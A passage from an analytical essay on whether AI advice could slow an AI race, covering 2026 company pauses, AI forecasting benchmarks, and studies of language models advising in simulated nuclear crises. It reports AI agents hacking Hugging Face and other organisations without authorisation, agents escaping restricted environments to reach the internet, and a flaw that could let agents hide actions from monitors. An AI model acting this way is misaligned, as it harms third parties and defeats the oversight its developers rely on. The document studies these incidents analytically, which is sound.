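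One of Carlsmith's examples shows how two countries could race while fully aware of the danger. Each puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Both would much prefer that neither rushed. But if a country expects its rival to rush, building superintelligence first lowers the risk by ten percentage points and lets that country shape the world if humanity survives. An adviser who confirmed these numbers would not change the country's decision, because it would still need a reason to believe that its rival would wait.

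Events in 2026 allow a rough test of the objection, because several people who run leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast.

### Warnings from companies that kept going

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, used to require the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outpaced its safety controls. Firstpost reported in February that a new version had removed this requirement. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company was still worried about AI; a month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay calling it a "serious civilisational challenge", according to The Next Web.

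In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July, without being asked to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

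His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Amodei's essay links to a letter from employees, also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei, promised to admit evaluators too, and said his company had been discussing its pace for weeks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally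 Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support as well. If these four meant what they said, they didn't need AI advice to recognize that the pace was dangerous.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models on 9 November. These releases didn't contradict Amodei's proposal, since he had said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. But they show how much a company can keep doing while calling for a slower pace.

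The financial pressure became clearer in October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. More than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If new models earn most of their money in six months, a six-week delay uses up almost a quarter of that time. Anthropic had also promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, no matter how its business performs. The company warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors.

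In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. He also found that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, which Amodei had named as his first concern, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

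Some critics doubt that the warnings are sincere, or that they go against the companies' interests. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, says that most business customers don't use the most advanced models, so developers could make more money by selling what they already have. A slowdown might also bring regulation that hurts cheaper rivals. Anthropic's revenue figures count against the first point, though a new model isn't necessarily a company's most advanced one. If Mikhailov is right, the companies' statements are weak evidence for the incentives objection, which depends on there being people who believe in the danger and would lose by acting on it.

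Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, so he doesn't want companies to set their own pace. He thinks regulation shapes those incentives, so nothing about the race is inevitable.

### What governments did with the warnings

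Amodei's second step needs government help because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance.

Later that month Trump and several leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. The accord recommends evaluators inside companies, as Amodei had, but a company that policed itself badly would be accountable mainly to itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, instead outlines a proposed law that would require companies to assess risks and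 submit to testing, and would limit how fast they could use AI to build better AI.

Trump's refusal doesn't show that better advice would have made no difference to him. Altman and Amodei say they see the danger and want others to slow down with them, but Trump's remark is about the prize, and he may think the danger is small. He could also be wrong about how much the winner would gain. Ignorance and incentives are hard to separate in a leader like this, because his beliefs about the prize are a large part of his incentive to race.

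### The pauses

Developers did pause several times in the second half of 2026. Some of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. The last affected pretraining, the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

| When | What the company held back | What came first | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its coming Astra model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity | Two weeks |
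| August | Anthropic: some training of unreleased models | Its discovery that Claude models had broken into three organisations | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns among its own researchers | Until a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out by early December |
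| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks |

Most of the early information came from the companies or from the victims of their models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The incentives that reward speed may therefore also keep an adviser from learning what has gone wrong.

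Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause brought significant costs and delays to research. The extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted that statement with Meta's acceleration.

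Anthropic paused some training after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had paused its riskier training environments and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's September pause followed a similar pattern. The company contained the incident, tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

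AI systems did play a part in that last pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training. The AI analysis helped people see a danger more clearly, and it probably also helped end the pause sooner.

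OpenAI also uses AI to monitor AI. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a small-scale version of what supporters of the proposal want, which is for people to hold back when an AI system warns them. But the company agreed to the rule in advance, and it loses little by halting one task. None of the accounts of these pauses describes anyone asking an AI adviser whether the company should slow down.

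METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified the fixes and had doubts about them.

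OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, saying it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* was calling a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model. The researchers' concerns kept one version from the public for a time, but it is unclear whether they slowed OpenAI's development much.

### Anthropic's delay in November

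Anthropic's latest delay is the best evidence against the objection, because no accident forced it. In his November essay, Amodei announced that pretraining of the company's next model would start in January instead of November. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He promised a longer delay if the safety work had not gone well enough by January.

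Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The company had already found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei said that AI was finding flaws on this scale across the industry. Amodei called six weeks, which would be half of a three-month lead, substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

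The company also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic may still use the model for safety work, and it decides which research qualifies.

*Same Song, New Ticker* gives several reasons to discount all this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The October filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and the blog post takes this to be the same delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) attributes the delay in the filing to the company's wish to protect its models and intellectual property from theft. The blog post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But better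 protection against theft is also good for business, so the delay was not purely a sacrifice for safety. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, and that criticism from people concerned with AI safety was growing. An important stock index added Anthropic at the end of the same day, which forced many funds to buy its shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Still, the day's trading gives little support to the claim that markets make caution impossible.

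Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June, and Amodei later said this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But this delayed a release, and a company can keep improving a model it hasn't released. Amodei has also paused the general release of some newer models, while others have continued to reach customers.

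### Incidents and forecasts

OpenAI's pauses in training, and Anthropic's in August, were short, and each followed an accident with the company's own models. An accident gives a company a specific problem to fix, and the pause can end once it is fixed. It also gives the company an incentive to pause. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and a company in that position risks lawsuits and lost customers if it carries on as before. So although these pauses show that developers can stop, they are not evidence that developers will act against their own interests.

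Acting on a forecast requires much more. Amodei warned of a swarm that could take over the internet, which hasn't happened, and no single repair would remove the danger. He wanted a delay of a year or two, and his own company has so far delayed its next model by six weeks. He asked every company to act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to his November essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, but those limits won't slow anyone until someone adopts them.

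Anthropic's November delay falls somewhere between the two. The company acted before an accident, but only for weeks, and it kept control over when to resume. METR had recently used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Supporters of the proposal hope leaders will act on this kind of analysis. But people rather than AI produced it, and it may not have influenced the decision, since Anthropic had disclosed a delay in October.

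So far the record supports a weaker form of the objection. Developers who say they understand the danger have slowed down briefly and alone, and none has accepted a long delay while its rivals continue. Telling Amodei again that AI is dangerous would add little. He already says it is, and he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

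Advice on other questions might still help, because many incentives rest on beliefs that could be wrong. An official who fears losing to China may race less if she learns that a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than people assume, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues. Advice about what to do with a pause could matter too. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He supports it now because researchers can learn so much from current models.

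Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find this out in time. An honest and capable AI adviser could help, since Amodei has said what he would do with the answer. But he has not said what evidence would convince him, and the company would have to reach that conclusion while its revenue depended on the next model.

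## How well AI systems forecast and analyse risk

AI advice can justify a slowdown only if it is accurate. Researchers can check the accuracy of forecasts of ordinary events weeks or months ahead, because AI systems now compete in public against expert human forecasters. During 2026 the best systems roughly caught up with the experts. But an adviser on AI policy would also have to judge rare, distant and unprecedented events, and there is much less evidence of how well AI systems forecast those.

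### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores:

- (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens
- (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's average score over many questions depends on both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose it rains on one day in five. A forecaster who says 20% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. A second forecaster can identify half the days as certain to stay dry, and says 0% on those days and 40% on the rest. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.12.

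ForecastBench, a widely used test of AI forecasting, converts Brier scores to a new scale using the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score). According to Epoch AI, a perfect score on this scale is 100 and an uninformed guess earns 50. The benchmark also adjusts for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most of the leading systems are programs that take ordinary language models through a research routine, starting with a search for evidence. GreeneiBot2, which won a spring 2026 tournament for bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, runs several news and web searches in parallel and takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question.

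The model then makes an estimate. Metaculus publishes the instructions for its own simple bots, which require the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen. Metaculus also reminds the model to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

Developers usually run this routine several times, often with models from different companies, and combine the results. Many take the median. Cassi, a British startup, has another model read the reasoning behind the estimates and produce the final forecast.

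Many developers also correct for systematic errors. If a system's past forecasts were too close to 50%, its developer can push new ones further away by raising the odds to a power, a simple form of Platt scaling. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and 90% becomes 96%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It estimates that all the software around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in models.

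### ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia pages. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about one-off events that call for more judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the results for July 2026. AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May on dataset questions, where fast access to data helps them. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute could not distinguish the system's overall accuracy from that of the superforecasters. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the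 time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, that probability was 14% to 16%, so they may well be slightly worse than the superforecasters.

This comparison is weakest on the human side. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's systems. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data from August, the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much towards their overall score as their 521 dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question.

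Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. The baseline's score can also change without new predictions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions, 4.5 points above the best AI system. By August, the published human score was 75.6, a drop as large as that lead, although the superforecasters had made no new predictions. Changes in the adjustment for difficulty or in the set of resolved questions probably caused the drop. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

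### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by giving the same new questions to bots and to its professional forecasters, or Pros. It hides the Pros' answers from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team scores 100 × ln(*b* ÷ *p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the true outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 50% and the Pros gave it 60%, the bot team scores about −18.

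| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest season, a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by about a quarter of a point per question, which is far too small a gap to show which team was better. Individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

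The spring comparison used 99 questions about events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The Pros did better on 64% of them, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice questions, and won by 3.5 on numerical questions. The set included only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions, so these differences could easily be luck.

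The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest that anyone can enter. An AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Both a ministry and its rivals could afford a good forecaster of this kind.

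The Cup is weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros. Its questions cover only about four months, and its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. A human forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen similarly compares such placings to "exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). But he thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance, mainly because they can do a week's research in half an hour.

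### Leaks, luck and choice of questions

Several earlier claims that AI had matched the best humans came from backtests, in which a system answers questions whose outcomes are already known. In one, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the advantage did not reappear on other questions, and that the researchers had recalibrated the system's forecasts but not the crowd's. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports parity with superforecasters, but this was also in a backtest, and about 1.65% of the system's search results revealed information from after the forecast date. When the same system forecast 64 live questions, the sample was too small to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market.

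Live tests remove most of the leaks, but a system can still do well by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which one respondent pointed out that, with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, at least one would win 64% of the time. Early leads can also disappear. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ForecastBench table in March, but only one still did in April.

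Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested several families of models on events after the end of their training data and found that accuracy varied widely with the topic and wording of the question. Recent news improved forecasts on some topics but worsened them on others, where the models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events, or lost track of how the question defined its terms. An AI adviser that reads press reports about a rival's secret AI programme could easily give too much weight to rumours.

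### Rare events

Ordinary forecasting scores are a poor measure of skill at estimating small risks. If an event's true chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the error adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected Brier score. Saying 0.1% when the true risk is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but adds only 0.00008. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap between the best AI and the superforecasters at 0.017, about 200 times as large. Even with 100 independent risks of 1% each, there is a 37% chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0.1% for each scores better than one who correctly said 1%.

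Some methods that win forecasting tournaments could make forecasts of small risks worse. One method raises the odds to the power of 1.5, which moves a 70% forecast to 78% but cuts a 1% forecast to 0.1%. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* warns that applying a single correction to every question can spoil extreme forecasts that were already well calibrated. Many winning bots also limit how low or high their forecasts can go, because one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. A bot with a floor of 2% would report a 0.1% risk as 2%. A developer could remove the floor before a minister uses the bot as an adviser, but the bot's tournament record would then come from a slightly different system.

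### Questions that begin with "if"

A minister deciding on a permit needs at least two forecasts, one for what happens if she grants it and one for what happens if she waits. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like these in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that specialists at the institute still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, though they expected gradual improvement and were preparing a better test. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports a reply from Cassi, which said it was confident in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions, but this is a company's claim about its own product.

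A correct conditional forecast can still mislead someone who has to make a choice. For example, some of the training pauses in 2026 followed break-ins by the developers' own models. A forecaster who learned from these cases might correctly conclude that developers who pause have more accidents, but the accidents caused the pauses. A minister deciding on a pause needs to know what it would do if everything else stayed the same.

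One approach is to forecast outcomes under many combinations of circumstances and compare forecasts that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. Researchers at the institute are testing the approach in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one decision, and play it out repeatedly to see the effect. Success in the game would be encouraging, but the adviser would still have to know which circumstances matter in the real world.

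### Forecasts over years

No AI system has a track record on questions that take years to resolve, because good AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. Forecasting usually gets harder the further ahead the event is. In a 2015 study of people, superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as an open question whether calibration on short-term, precise questions carries over to distant, vague ones such as when AGI will arrive.

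Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an informal trial in which the blogger asked two commercial systems how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. FutureSearch gave 7% and Preseen 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. FutureSearch took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The agreement suggests that the systems reason much as a skilled person does, but nobody will know until 2040 whether that reasoning was sound.

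FutureSearch also explained its answer as a chain of obstacles, including the number of viruses, the project's timetable and people's reluctance to use preventive sprays. A useful risk analysis looks much like this. But tournaments score only the final probability, so they do not test whether a system has found the right obstacles or understood how they are connected. A system's skill at modelling risk therefore has to be inferred from its skill at forecasting.

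### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress have been unusually inaccurate. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. It lists as one of their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI, using a definition that is easier to meet than many others, moved from about 50 years away in 2020 to less than ten years away in 2025.

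People who work on AI have made the same kind of mistake. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions she made that January. She had predicted the length of software tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that AI could complete with a 50% success rate. By early March her figure already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, but when she tried to score this prediction, she found the evidence more ambiguous than she had assumed.

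Bolder forecasts have sometimes done better. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted very fast progress. The essay claimed that AI would outperform college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, which the scorecard rates as on track. The scorecard also finds rough support for the essay's estimate of how fast computing power and algorithms would improve. The grader admits that the only verdict of "wrong" depends on how one reads an ambiguous passage. A more generous or more hostile reader could probably have scored the essay differently.

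Extending a trend line also predicted AI's forecasting ability fairly well. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's trend projected that AI would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June, on market questions in August and overall in November. AI reached all three milestones between one and four months early. By contrast, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, and a bot won. That single result is weak evidence against their judgement, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven.

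There are two main explanations for the poor record. One is that AI skills in mathematics, coding and other areas tend to improve together, so four years of misses may reflect a single mistake, and forecasters may do better from now on. The other is that the usual forecasting method may not suit the subject. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, and Metaculus instructs its bots to do the same. This works for elections and wars, but an intelligence explosion has no precedent, so the method could produce a low estimate whatever the evidence.

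Developers can't easily fix this by telling a system to assume faster progress. Specialists told Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters then raise their numbers on every question about AI, without working out what the assumption implies. So an AI adviser that forecasts trade and elections well could underestimate how soon AI will automate AI research. Its estimate of the danger could be wrong in either direction, because faster progress doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. Nobody has a scored record of forecasting AI catastrophes, either.

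Well-informed people still disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think chance affects these events so much that skilled people are already near the limit of accuracy. These contests can test that prediction. The results so far fit it, but they would also fit a system that was passing the human level and still improving. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be clear within about two years.

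If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI advice will be cheaper and faster than the best human advice but not much more accurate. It would still be useful, because a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, so few officials ask for one. An AI system could answer a hundred questions about a permit in an afternoon. But such a small gain in accuracy would weaken the hope that AI could identify a danger human experts had missed.

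The same blogger also asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch put it at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. The blogger, who belongs to a movement campaigning for such a treaty, decided that these systems probably don't forecast this kind of question well. That was reasonable, given the evidence on unprecedented events. A chief executive could give the same reason for doubting a forecast that the company's next model was too dangerous to build.

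## Which way AI advisers lean, and who can bend them

An AI system that forecasts well may still give advice that favours racing, and the people who build or consult it may skew that advice. Most of the evidence on how language models treat rivals comes from simulated military crises, in which researchers ask a model to advise a state or play its leader.

### Models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. Eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that included disarmament and nuclear attack. The researchers ran the experiment ten times for each combination of five models and three starting situations. The countries' military strength grew under every model in every situation.

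When the simulation began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 chose a nuclear attack in about 0.2% of its actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose one in about 7% of its actions. The last stages of training therefore let a developer greatly change a model's advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models had similar results.

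In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis near Taiwan in which a new American weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams, with 80 games for each configuration. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Where they differed, the models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, but all three were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon.

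Adding the president's orders to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, even though the orders were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order of importance. Yet describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

These models are now long out of date. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven somewhat newer ones with multiple-choice questions. The team came from the American think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. They turned 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions by changing the countries involved, and ran the three commercial models five times.

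When the only choice was whether to use force, three of the seven models recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The smaller of two Llama models also recommended force far more often than the larger one. But on whether to join or keep international agreements, every model recommended cooperation to each of these five countries more than 75% of the time, which is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to negotiate a slowdown.

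*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games and newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The most conciliatory thing they did was return to the starting position, which they chose 6.9% of the time.

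GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. A government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will win everything may tell an adviser that it faces a similar deadline.

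Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, went back to multiple-choice questions, with eight models and 151 scenarios. They asked every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, the advice varied as follows:

| What changed | What happened to the advice |
|---|---|
| The model | The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model |
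| The country | Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea |
| Extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike | Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often |
| Nothing except the order of the options | All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions |

Even the language a model reasons in can affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

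### From nuclear crises to the pace of AI

An adviser on AI policy would face some of the same pressures as these simulated leaders, including a rival with unclear intentions and a possible advantage in moving first. The military build-up in Rivera's simulations is the closest parallel to an AI race. But a reckless training run could also harm the country that started it, whereas the harm in a crisis game mostly comes from what one side does to the other. Slowing AI down also postpones medical and commercial benefits, which the games leave out.

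Models have probably also learned different things about the two subjects. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, which may push models towards escalation. The many published warnings about advanced AI could push models towards caution.

A model's behaviour on one question doesn't reliably carry over to another, even within nuclear policy. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of their eight models. They found significant differences in 27 pairs on escalation, 10 on arms control, and none on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. If a model that stands out on one nuclear question can be typical on another, its behaviour in a missile crisis is weak evidence of what it would advise about a training run.

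The inconsistency may carry over better than the aggression. A minister who asks twice whether to grant a permit might be told to wait the first time and to grant it the second. Adding "grant it with conditions" to her list of options might also change the recommendation, since models in the 2025 benchmark recommended major interventions less often when a middle option was available.

### Asked about AI itself

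Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a more relevant question: how likely is AI to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers had disagreed far more about the same question, with a median of 5% and the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

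In 88% of their answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This is evidence against the fear that developers have already trained such concerns out of their models. But about 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably reflect an average of what people have written. A minister who consulted ten models might get similar estimates from all of them and mistake these for independent expert opinions.

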